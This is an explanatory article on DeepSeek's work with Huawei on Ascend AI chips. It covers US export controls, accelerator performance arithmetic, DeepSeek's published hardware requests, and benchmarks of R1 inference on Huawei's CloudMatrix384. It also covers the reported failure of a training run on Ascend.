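# DeepSeek's work with Huawei on the design of Ascend AI chips

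## The two companies, their chips and the US export rules

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of artificial intelligence (AI) models, is helping the Chinese technology company Huawei shape the design of its future AI chips, according to two unnamed people cited in The Information's news report *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* (19 October 2026). Such a collaboration could help China build the most capable AI models without chips from Nvidia, the American market leader. US law bars Nvidia from selling its best chips to China.

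### DeepSeek and Huawei

Liang Wenfeng, a hedge-fund manager, founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 with money from his fund, High-Flyer. The company releases its main models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and run the model on their own machines. It became famous abroad in January 2025 with R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers and came close to the best American systems of the time. DeepSeek said the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million, a figure that excludes earlier research and the purchase of the chips. Investors feared that AI might need far fewer chips than they had assumed, and on 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value.

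DeepSeek nevertheless trained V3 on Nvidia's hardware. In September 2026, leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still relied largely on Nvidia to train their models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Liang told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

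Huawei is much older and larger than DeepSeek. Ren Zhengfei founded it in Shenzhen in 1987, and it grew into one of the world's biggest makers of telecommunications equipment and smartphones. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designs chips, including Ascend, the family of AI accelerators that Huawei introduced in 2018. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which exporters may not send listed US technology without a licence. The sanctions badly hurt Huawei's phone business, and in November 2020 it sold its Honor brand, but it kept designing chips. The Straits Times reported that Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new staff in September 2026 that Ascend should be able to run every AI model, in China and beyond.

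### What an AI chip does

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it does many multiplications and additions with very large tables of numbers called parameters. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for this arithmetic, with thousands of small units that calculate at the same time.

Four quantities describe most of what such a chip can do. Computing speed is the number of multiplications and additions it can do per second. Memory capacity, in gigabytes, limits how large a model it can hold. Memory bandwidth is how fast data can move from that memory into the processor. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed right beside the processor, to increase this rate. Interconnect bandwidth is how fast data can move from one chip to another.

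Which of the four matters most depends on the job. Running a trained model to answer users, called inference, has two phases. The model reads the prompt during prefill, then writes the answer one token at a time during decode. As an example, an imaginary accelerator performs 1,000 trillion operations a second and has 128 gigabytes of memory, which it reads at 4,000 gigabytes a second. It runs a model with 100 billion parameters stored in FP8, a number format that uses 8 bits, or one byte, for each. The model fills 100 gigabytes, and each token requires about 200 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter.

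To write a single token, the chip has to read all 100 gigabytes of parameters, which takes 25 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.2 milliseconds. The calculating units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and a chip with twice the computing speed would write hardly any faster. During prefill, the chip can read the parameters once for all the prompt's tokens, because they are all available from the start. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the reading still takes 25 milliseconds but the arithmetic takes 400, so the time depends mainly on computing speed.

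Operators reduce the problem in decode by serving many users together, so that each reading of the parameters is shared among them. But the model also keeps a record of every conversation in memory, and the chip must read that too. If each record takes one gigabyte, the remaining 28 gigabytes can hold records for 28 users. Generating one token for each user then takes 32 milliseconds of reading and 5.6 of arithmetic, so bandwidth is still the limit. More memory would make room for more users. A 4-bit format, FP4, would halve the space the parameters take and the time needed to read them, but lose some precision.

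DeepSeek's V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its 671 billion parameters are divided among many sub-networks, and each token passes through only a few of them, so the model uses about 37 billion parameters per token. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may need different sub-networks. At one byte per parameter, the whole model would need at least six of the imaginary accelerators. Tokens then have to travel between chips to reach the right sub-network, and a slow interconnect can delay the rest of the computation.

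### Why training is harder

Training has two stages. In pre-training, by far the larger stage, a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then adjusts the model's behaviour and skills. It often includes a lot of inference, because in one common method the model writes many answers and training reinforces those that score well.

As a rule of thumb, pre-training takes six operations per parameter per token, because the computer has to calculate how each parameter should change as well as what the model predicts. Training the 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 190 years on one imaginary accelerator at full speed. Real jobs run below full speed, but 2,000 accelerators at a utilisation of 40% (the share of theoretical computing speed that a job achieves) would finish in about three months.

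For those three months, the 2,000 chips must work as one machine. At every step they exchange their proposed changes to the parameters, which puts a heavy load on the interconnect. They also need far more memory than they would for inference, commonly around 16 bytes per parameter, because training software stores running totals as well as the parameters. One broken chip can halt the whole job until engineers restart it from a saved copy, and a small arithmetic fault can spoil weeks of work before anyone notices. Failures disrupt inference less, because the operator can send a failed server's users to another server. Consistent with this, Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that by mid-2026 Chinese chipmakers had found success with inference but were struggling with training.

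### Who designs, makes and programs a chip

Nvidia and HiSilicon design their processors with specialised software, much of it American, and have them made by foundries, factories that make chips to other firms' designs. The leading foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), and the largest in mainland China is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). Foundries depend on machines from a few American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Another step, called packaging, joins the memory and processor into one unit.

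Each operation in a model runs on a chip as a kernel, a small program for one task, and a fast kernel is closely fitted to a particular chip's memory and calculating units. Nvidia has offered its software platform, CUDA, since 2007, and programmers have built a huge stock of kernels, libraries and tools on it. Huawei's counterpart is CANN. A developer who moves from Nvidia to Ascend must replace or rewrite the CUDA-specific code, check that the results still match, and tune it again for speed, which most developers would rather avoid. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that developers for years fitted the software that serves most large models to CUDA, and that adapting it to Ascend took long effort and brought slow returns. This pattern reinforces itself because programmers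 write for the chips that most people own, and buyers choose the chips that already have software.

### US limits on chips, foundries and memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, began to restrict sales of AI chips to China as a whole in October 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for US lawmakers, describes the rules and Nvidia's responses. The first rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, with the interconnect cut to 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 600 on the A100. DeepSeek used the H800. In October 2023 the bureau closed this gap with new thresholds for total computing performance and for performance relative to chip size. Nvidia then made the H20, which has much less computing power but ample memory bandwidth, so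 by the arithmetic above it is poor for pre-training but rather good for decode.

Since then the policy has wavered. The US government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in spring 2025, then approved sales that August in return for 15% of the proceeds. By then, Chinese regulators were raising security concerns about the chip. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, again for a payment to the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Morgan Lewis's *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reports that the bureau changed its licensing policy to match in January 2026, with strict certification requirements for exporters.

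The rules on access from abroad, by contrast, have tightened. Guidance issued in mid-2026 restated that Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries cannot freely buy advanced chips either, though lawyers saw it as more a clarification than a new curb, according to Liu (2026), *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* A larger change took effect on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) began requiring exporters to have a licence to supply foreign data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in its number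 format. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a large pre-training run needs.

US limits on what Huawei can make started before these limits on what DeepSeek can buy or rent. In May 2020 the bureau extended US jurisdiction to any company in the world that used American technology, software or equipment to produce chips for Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. The Congressional Research Service notes that Huawei later got Ascend chips from TSMC by placing orders through other design firms. The rule of November 2026 leaves foundries fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from a Chinese designer falls outside the controls.

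Limits on tools constrain chip production in China. From October 2022 the United States restricted the sale to China of equipment for making advanced chips, and it persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to align their own rules. The most important machines are for lithography, which prints circuits with light. The newest kind uses extreme ultraviolet light. A foundry without it can still print fine detail by exposing the same layer several times on older machines, but this is slower and ruins more chips. In December 2024 the bureau tightened the tool controls again and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. The controls have always had gaps. According to the Congressional Research Service, several factories with ties to Huawei were still off the list in September 2025, and officials reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC in the six months from November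 2020.

The same December 2024 package introduced China-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which cut Huawei and other Chinese chip designers off from the latest HBM made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Some experts consider memory the tightest constraint on Ascend, and in 2025 Chinese negotiators pressed Washington to relax the HBM controls. The three sets of limits partly work against one another. Keeping Nvidia's best chips from Chinese developers gives Huawei more customers, but the rules on foundries, tools and memory make it hard for Huawei to supply them.

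### The May 2025 guidance on Ascend

On 13 May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security went further and addressed users of Huawei's chips in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025). General Prohibition 10, an older rule, forbids anyone to buy, sell, use, finance or service an item under US export jurisdiction while knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. The bureau reasoned that any advanced Chinese AI chip was probably designed with American software or made on equipment derived from American technology. If so, the designer needed a US licence to send its files to the foundry, and the foundry needed another to send back the chips. Without those licences, the chip's production likely broke the law, and anyone who uses the chip may be breaking it too. The guidance lists the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as chips covered by this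 presumption. Penalties include fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges, with an exception for those who obtain a chip only to test its capabilities.

The document's reach was disputed from the first week. The Japan Times reported that the Commerce Department first said using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US controls, then changed its statement to speak of the "risks" of using them, while Beijing accused Washington of undermining trade talks in Geneva. The softer wording fits the document better, since a presumption leaves room for a user to show that the licences existed, though few could in practice. Crowell & Moring's client note, *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, treats the restrictions as binding on both American and foreign users.

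The guidance still appears to be in force. In September 2026 Malaysia was leaning towards the 910C for a national AI project worth about $494 million. Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, treated the warning as current and noted that no government had yet openly defied it. When Huawei offered Egypt 2,008 Ascend chips in August, no one had confirmed a completed sale of the chips abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*. The bureau's summary of its November 2026 rule lists no change to the guidance, but the rule adds a licence requirement for most exports of advanced American chips to Malaysia, which may make Huawei's offer more attractive there.

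Huawei's newer chips, the 950 and 960, are not among the three chips the bureau named, but it called its list illustrative and applied the same reasoning to any Chinese chip above the control threshold. By that reasoning, DeepSeek takes a legal risk whenever it runs a model on Ascend, even inside China. The risk is probably small, because American officials have little power to enforce the rules there and losing export privileges would matter less to a company that already cannot freely buy Nvidia's best chips.

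## What DeepSeek asked chipmakers to change, 2024 to May 2025

DeepSeek published detailed advice to chipmakers almost two years before The Information reported its work with Huawei. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published that December, includes a list of suggestions for "AI hardware vendors". *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper from May 2025, expands the list and explains the reasons behind it. Liang Wenfeng is one of its fifteen authors. DeepSeek addressed both papers to the whole industry, and most of the hardware it criticised was Nvidia's. The requests show what a model developer can contribute to chip design, but not what Huawei has adopted.

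### How DeepSeek fitted V3 to the H800

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, in 256 servers of eight. The H800 is from the same generation as the H100, Hopper, but its NVLink connections, which join the chips inside a server, run at 400 gigabytes a second instead of the H100's 900. The 400 counts both directions, so a chip could send at most 200, and in practice DeepSeek got about 160. To make up for some of the loss, each server had eight network cards, one per chip, which each sent data to other servers at 50 gigabytes a second over InfiniBand, a fast type of network. The network layout could in theory have joined 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that policy and regulatory constraints kept the cluster to just over two thousand.

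These chips could calculate much faster than they could exchange data, and DeepSeek designed the model around that imbalance. It ran most of V3's matrix multiplications in FP8 instead of BF16, the usual 16-bit training format. This doubles the theoretical computing speed and reduces the data that chips store and send. Few developers had trained large models this way, so DeepSeek first tested it on two smaller ones, training each on about a trillion tokens. Their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, stayed within 0.25% of the loss with BF16. DeepSeek kept the most sensitive parts of V3 in higher precision, including the attention calculations and the router, which chooses the sub-networks that process each token.

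DeepSeek also had to design the router around the slow network. In training, it spread each layer's 256 experts evenly over eight servers, and the router picks eight experts for every token. A token whose experts sit on eight different servers would have to cross InfiniBand eight times, so DeepSeek limited each token to at most four servers. The token crosses InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips inside. The limit halves the worst case. The average saving is smaller, about a quarter or more, because eight experts picked at random would sit on only about 5.3 servers. The drawback is that a token sometimes can't use an expert that would have suited it better. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek dropped the limit in its next main model and reorganised the training to keep it efficient.

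Even with the limit, moving tokens between servers took about as long as the computation. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets the chips process one batch of text while another is in transit, so the transfers add almost no time.

The last adaptation reduces memory use. To write a new token, a model uses information from the earlier ones through a step called attention. For each earlier token it stores keys, which determine how relevant that token is, and values, which hold the information to pass on. These make up the record of a conversation that takes up so much memory during decode. V3 has 128 attention heads, which run in parallel, and each uses a key of 128 numbers and a value of the same size, so a plain design would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 instead stores 512 numbers from which it can compute all the keys and values, plus 64 that encode the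 token's position. Across 61 layers, at two bytes per number, that comes to 576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token. Zhao and colleagues compare this with two other open models, whose attention heads save memory by sharing keys and values. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Developer | Memory per token | Memory for a 100,000-token conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 70 KB | 7 GB |
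| Qwen-2.5 72B | Alibaba | 328 KB | 33 GB |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | Meta | 516 KB | 52 GB |

In all of these cases, DeepSeek adapted its model to a fixed chip. It asked for hardware changes where changing the model or its software was not enough, or took too many resources.

### More precise addition

To calculate each number in the result of a matrix multiplication, a chip multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the products, often thousands of them. Nvidia's chips do this in tensor cores, units built for matrix arithmetic. DeepSeek noticed that on the H800 these units added FP8 products less precisely than it expected. They take 32 products at a time, line them up with the largest number in the sum, keep about 14 binary digits and cut off the rest. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, independently confirmed this on other Hopper chips, where they measured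 13 binary digits after the leading one. They also found that the FP8 units in both Hopper and Ada, a sister generation, line up the running total together with the new products. As the total grows, the units therefore cut off more of each product.

Suppose a chip has to add 4,096 products, each of them 1.125 × 1.125 = 1.265625. FP8 can hold 1.125 exactly, and the correct total is 5,184. The running total is exact until it reaches 256. After that, the 14 digits no longer reach down to 1/64, the last binary digit of each product, so the tensor core cuts every product to 1.25. Once the total passes 4,096, the smallest step it can keep is 0.5, so the tensor core cuts every product to 1. The chip gets 4,923.5, which is 5% too low.

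This is a deliberately bad case, because all the products are positive and every cut pushes the total in the same direction. With random matrices and sums of the same length, DeepSeek measured a maximum relative error of nearly 2%. That is still a lot for a training run, which repeats such sums an enormous number of times. The error also grows with the length of the sum, so it tends to be worse in larger models.

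DeepSeek's remedy was to move the subtotal to the chip's general-purpose cores after every 128 products. Those cores add in FP32, a 32-bit format. In the example, 128 products add up to 162, which 14 binary digits can hold exactly, and 32 of these subtotals add up to 5,184. The method works, but it requires moving the subtotals back and forth, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calls it a compromise forced by a deficiency in the hardware. DeepSeek asked for tensor cores that add at higher precision. Zhao and colleagues suggested FP32 or an adjustable precision, so that a developer could choose exact sums for training and faster, less exact ones for inference.

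Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, largely solved the problem. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the B200, a Blackwell chip, keeps 25 binary digits after the leading one, enough to compute the example exactly. DeepSeek's request is very unlikely to have caused this, since Nvidia had announced Blackwell before DeepSeek published it. Similarly, if a later Huawei chip matches DeepSeek's list, that alone doesn't show that DeepSeek influenced its design.

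Customers may also have to find such limits themselves. According to *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026), Nvidia's documentation says only that Hopper adds FP8 products at a precision between half and single, and it gives no figure for the B200. A developer working with the chip's designers could learn the precision, and object to it, before production.

### Scaling in small groups

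FP8 also covers a narrow range. In the version DeepSeek used, the largest number is 448, and precision falls quickly below about 0.016. Software therefore divides all the numbers in a table by a common scaling factor before converting them, then multiplies the result by that factor. One unusually large number can make the smaller ones inaccurate. If the largest entry is 4,480, the factor has to be 10, and an ordinary entry of 0.05 becomes 0.005, which FP8 rounds to about 0.0059, an error of 17%.

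DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scaling factor, so that an outlier would affect only its own group. It divided the parameters into blocks of 128 by 128, and the activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer, into runs of 128 numbers belonging to one token.

The H800's tensor cores had no way to apply so many scaling factors. DeepSeek's software already sent each subtotal of 128 products to the general-purpose cores, so it had them multiply the subtotal by the factors before adding it to the total. DeepSeek asked for tensor cores that take in the scaling factors along with the numbers and finish the whole sum internally. Subtotals would then no longer need to move to the general-purpose cores, provided the tensor cores' addition was also precise enough. Zhao and colleagues name Blackwell, which supports scaling in even smaller groups, as a chip that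 already does this. In August 2025, DeepSeek announced a scaling format with its V3.1 model.

DeepSeek designed an 8-bit format, LogFMT, to compress the data that chips send one another by storing the logarithm of each number. In tests on models of about 7 billion parameters, it was more accurate than FP8 at the same size. But the H800 was slow at logarithms and exponentials, and converting numbers to and from LogFMT could add 50% to 100% overhead to communication. DeepSeek therefore did not use the format, and asked for chips with built-in units for compressing and decompressing data.

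### Fewer trips to memory

Converting numbers to FP8 also wasted memory bandwidth. The H800 had to read the BF16 results of one calculation from its high-bandwidth memory, convert them, write the FP8 versions back, and read those for the next multiplication. This moved four bytes per number, two in the first read and one each in the write and the second read. A chip that converted the numbers during the first read would move only two. DeepSeek asked for this, or for simple circuits beside the memory that would convert numbers before they left it.

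DeepSeek also wanted chips that could directly read a table with its rows and columns swapped. The backward half of each training step, which calculates how the parameters should change, needs some of the same tables in this swapped order. On the H800, this meant reading the table, undoing the FP8 conversion, swapping the rows and columns, converting the table again and storing the result.

Zhao and colleagues also proposed stacking memory on top of the processor. They cited an estimate that language models' memory needs grow by more than 1,000% a year, while the capacity of high-speed memory grows by less than 50%. Stacking is much harder than the other memory requests because it requires a change in manufacturing. The other requests would help any chipmaker, but they should help Huawei more than Nvidia, because US controls cut Huawei off from the latest high-bandwidth memory. A chip that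 moves fewer bytes can do more with slower memory.

### A separate unit for communication

An H800 has 132 cores, each with its own tensor units, and in training DeepSeek assigned up to 20 of them to communication. These 20 cores copied data in and out of the network buffers, passed tokens from InfiniBand to NVLink, added up the results returned by the experts, and converted number formats. Their tensor units were idle, so about 15% of the chip's cores were unavailable for the model's arithmetic. Freeing them would raise the number of cores doing that arithmetic by 18%, though training would speed up by less where memory or the network limits its speed.

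DeepSeek asked for a separate, cheaper processor to take over this work, either on the chip or in the network. It cited Nvidia's existing SHARP technology as a model for the network version. For inference, DeepSeek had already found a partial solution in which the network cards handle all transfers between experts, leaving the cores free.

### One network inside and between servers

Much of that work is needed only because the H800 has two networks, NVLink and InfiniBand. They run at different speeds and follow different rules, so DeepSeek's software had to translate between them for every token. The limit of four servers per token made this harder, because the software had to send one copy of the token to each server and then distribute it within the server. DeepSeek asked for a single network, or at least a single interface to both. A core would then request a transfer, and the hardware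 would find the route, duplicate the token where several experts need it, and add up their outputs on the way back.

Speed mattered as much as convenience. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast V3 could generate text if every chip held one expert and handled 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts, eight chosen by the router and one shared by all tokens. It is sent to each expert as about 7,000 one-byte numbers, and the results return as two-byte numbers. The total is 32 × 9 × 7,000 × 3, or about 6 million bytes, which take 121 microseconds to send at InfiniBand's 50 gigabytes a second. Because DeepSeek alternates between two batches to hide the delay, every layer needs two such exchanges, and 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds. A user would therefore get at most 67 tokens a second, however fast the chips could calculate.

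The same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens a second for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 chips at 900 gigabytes a second in each direction. Both numbers are theoretical ceilings, because they leave out network delays and assume that computation never takes longer than data transfer. That assumption fails for long conversations, where attention takes most of the time. The comparison still explains why DeepSeek cared so much about the interconnect, since a reasoning model like R1 may generate thousands of tokens for a single answer, both in post-training and in use.

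Zhao and colleagues mention Huawei's Unified Bus as a candidate for a common network, along with two industry standards, Ultra Ethernet and UALink. Huawei engineers had described Unified Bus two months earlier in *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *UB-Mesh* presents it as a single type of link for accelerators, ordinary processors and switches, whereas an Nvidia-based system combines NVLink, InfiniBand and a third type, PCIe. A rack holds 64 accelerators with direct links among them, and a larger system can connect about 8,000. This design closely resembles what DeepSeek had asked for in December 2024, but the resemblance is no evidence that Huawei followed the request, because Huawei had already made the hardware modules by March 2025 and so almost certainly began the work before DeepSeek asked.

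The two companies also expected different traffic between chips. Liao and colleagues analysed an internal Huawei mixture-of-experts model and found that about 97% of its training traffic came from splitting single layers and long texts across chips, mostly close neighbours. Sending tokens to experts accounted for only 1.5%. They therefore gave neighbouring chips the fastest links and distant chips slower ones. When training V3, DeepSeek avoided splitting layers because the H800's NVLink was too slow for it. Its main communication load was the traffic to experts, in which every chip sends data to many others, near and far. Liao and colleagues did plan for such exchanges, and they note that other models may have different traffic patterns. Still, a network designed only around Huawei's own model could suit DeepSeek's poorly. A model developer can tell a chip designer early on what traffic its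 next models will produce, so that the designer doesn't have to guess.

### Detecting faults

Besides crashed servers and broken links, DeepSeek worried about silent data corruption, in which a hardware fault produces a wrong number without an error signal. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that such faults get past error-correcting codes, the usual protection for memory, and that even an isolated one can disrupt training. The damage is hard to judge from the first symptoms. In the *TrainSDC* (2026) experiments, some errors that caused a large jump faded as training went on, while others biased later steps and did lasting harm.

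DeepSeek made this request even though it reported that V3's training never had a loss spike it could not recover from and never had to go back to an earlier copy of the model. But V3 used only 2,048 chips, and the chance that at least one chip fails rises with the number of chips used. According to *TrainSDC*, Google's Gemini team estimated that at its much larger scale, silent errors could affect training every one to two weeks.

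Zhao and colleagues proposed that chips detect their own calculation errors, either with checksums or by repeating calculations in hardware. One well-known checksum works for matrix multiplication. Before multiplying two tables of numbers, the chip adds an extra row to the first, containing the sum of each column. In the result, the extra row should equal the sum of the rows above it, and if a single number is wrong, its column no longer adds up. The extra row adds very little computation when the table has thousands of rows. Rounding makes the sums differ slightly even when the chip is working correctly, so the check has to accept small differences and will miss small errors. More precise addition would allow a stricter check.

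DeepSeek also wanted vendors to supply diagnostic software with their chips, so that customers could test for hidden faults themselves. Huawei's design in *UB-Mesh* includes one spare accelerator for every 64, which takes over when another fails, but the spare doesn't help when a faulty chip appears to be working normally.

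## First attempts to run and train DeepSeek models on Ascend, 2025

While DeepSeek was publishing its requests, Huawei was getting DeepSeek's models to work on its existing chips. By June 2025, R1 inference ran on Ascend at about 90% of the speed of an Nvidia H100. DeepSeek's attempt to train a new model on Ascend that year reportedly failed.

### R1 on CloudMatrix384

Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) described the inference work in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. Most of them work for Huawei, and the rest for SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that runs AI models as a cloud service. CloudMatrix384 is a supernode, a group of accelerators linked so closely that software can treat them almost as one machine. It has 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 ordinary processors in 48 servers. The 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2024, joins two identical dies (pieces of silicon) in one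 package with 128 gigabytes of memory.

Unified Bus, the Huawei network that DeepSeek had mentioned as a candidate for a common standard, connects all the processors. Bandwidth between servers is at least 97% of the bandwidth within a server, and latency is less than a microsecond higher. This largely removes the gap between fast and slow links that DeepSeek had to work around on the H800. But Huawei began designing the machine before mixture-of-experts models became common, so DeepSeek's requests can't have prompted it.

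Prefill and decode strain different parts of a chip, so Zuo and colleagues gave each phase its own chips. Their test used 256 of the 384 chips, with 96 handling prefill in six independent groups of 16 and the other 160 working together on decode. Those 160 chips contain 320 dies, and in each layer every die held one expert: 256 held the experts that the router chooses from, 32 held copies of the shared expert, and 32 held duplicates to spread the load of busy experts. Each die therefore had few parameters to read, which speeds up decode, but every token had to travel to several other dies and back in each layer, which would have cancelled out the gain on a slow interconnect.

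The third part of the system, a cache, stored the keys and values from earlier conversations in the servers' ordinary memory. A follow-up question arrives with the whole conversation so far, and the cache lets the system load the saved keys and values instead of calculating them again. Many inference systems send the question to the server that holds this data, even when that server is busy. On CloudMatrix384, any chip could read any of the cached data at about the same speed, so a free chip could process the question instead. When the cache held 90% of a prompt, prefill throughput was 2.28 times as high as without the cache, and the wait for the first token was 59% shorter.

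The 910C cannot calculate in FP8, the format in which DeepSeek released R1. Its 8-bit format is INT8, which holds whole numbers from −128 to 127. INT8 numbers are evenly spaced, while FP8 numbers are closer together near zero, where most of a model's numbers lie. Huawei and SiliconFlow therefore searched for scaling factors that kept the conversion errors small, and left the most sensitive operations in 16 or 32 bits. They tested the converted model against DeepSeek's own online service on 16 benchmarks. It scored higher on five and was never more than 0.73 points behind. Huawei's next generation, the Ascend 950, supports FP8 and does not need this conversion.

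### How fast it was

Zuo and colleagues compared their results with figures that others had published for Nvidia's chips. SGLang, in the second row, is an open-source program for serving models. All figures are in tokens per second per chip.

| System | Prefill | Prefill with evenly loaded experts | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, Huawei's software | 5,655 | 6,688 | 1,943 |
| Nvidia H100, SGLang | 6,288 | 7,417 | 2,172 |
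| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's test | – | 7,839 | 2,325 |
| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | – | 1,850 |

In practice some experts receive more tokens than others, and the other chips have to wait for the ones that hold them. The third column gives figures for an even load. Its first two figures are projections, and Zuo and colleagues only suspect that DeepSeek's test had a nearly even load. Huawei's headline figure of 6,688 comes from this column, so 5,655 better reflects the machine's actual performance.

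Per chip, the 910C was about 10% slower than the H100 in both prefill and decode. The only result it beat was from DeepSeek's live service, which handled uneven demand from real users. Huawei's claim to have beaten Nvidia's chips uses a different measure, throughput divided by theoretical computing speed. The results imply a theoretical speed of about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the 910C and almost 2,000 trillion for the two Nvidia chips. By this measure, the 910C did 18% better than the H100 in prefill, which is good evidence that Huawei's software used the chip well. Its 17% lead in decode is weaker evidence, because decode depends mostly on memory bandwidth, so a chip with less computing speed automatically looks more efficient.

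The decode results also depend on Zuo and colleagues' assumption that 70% of R1's extra-token predictions would be right. R1 can predict one extra token at each step and check it in the next. The SGLang result also used simulated predictions. Each 910C served 96 users at once, and each user got a token about every 49 milliseconds. When Zuo and colleagues required a token every 15 milliseconds, a chip could serve only eight users, and its throughput fell to 538 tokens a second.

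The interconnect was the machine's clearest advantage. Zuo and colleagues timed the exchange of tokens among 256 processors, counting each die of a 910C as one. Sending tokens to the experts took 152 microseconds, compared with 194 on H800s linked by InfiniBand, and returning the results took 149 microseconds, compared with 360. The advantage in sending shrank as the group grew, with each die's rate falling from 71 gigabytes a second in a group of eight to 54 in a group of 256. The team left this problem for later work. Huawei published a second paper that August, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025).

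### The failed training run

*Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* (Olcott and Wu, Financial Times, 14 August 2025) reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R2, its planned successor to R1, on Ascend. Three people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips after R1 came out in January. DeepSeek then ran into persistent technical problems and switched to Nvidia for training, keeping Ascend for inference. Two people said that Huawei had sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office to help, but that DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. This is the first known posting of Huawei engineers to DeepSeek, more than a year before The Information reported that engineers there were working on chip design.

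Olcott and Wu cited industry insiders who said that Chinese chips in general were unstable, had slower links between them, and had software inferior to Nvidia's. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) repeated these weaknesses as problems with Huawei's processors. Any of the three could plausibly have stopped DeepSeek's run, but Olcott and Wu did not say which did.

One failed chip can stop a whole training run, so even if each chip rarely fails, a large run can stop often. Suppose each chip causes a stop once every two years on average. A run on 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek used for V3, would then stop about every eight and a half hours. If restarting and redoing lost work takes an hour each time, the run loses 12% of its time. If each chip instead causes a stop every six months, the run stops about every two hours and loses almost half its time.

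The CloudMatrix384 measurements, which seem at odds with the complaint about slow links, came from a single supernode. 2,048 chips would fill more than five supernodes, and data travels between them over a separate, more conventional network. DeepSeek may instead have trained on ordinary eight-chip servers, which lack the supernode's interconnect.

Training would have required more software work than inference. To run R1, Huawei needed kernels that calculate the model's output. Training also needs kernels for the backward pass of each step, and DeepSeek had written its FP8 training code and its scheduling method for the H800. DeepSeek could not easily have reused the conversion to INT8 either, because Huawei and SiliconFlow had chosen the scaling factors once, for finished parameters, and parameters change at every step of training. DeepSeek would probably have had to train in BF16 and lose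 the speed it had gained from 8-bit arithmetic. This is an inference from the chip's design, since nobody has reported which format DeepSeek used.

Neither company responded to the Financial Times, and neither has confirmed that the run took place. The newspaper did not report which Ascend chip DeepSeek used or how many. It is also unclear whether the problems arose in pre-training or post-training. A failure in post-training would be stronger evidence against Ascend, because that stage is smaller and consists partly of inference, which the chips could already do.

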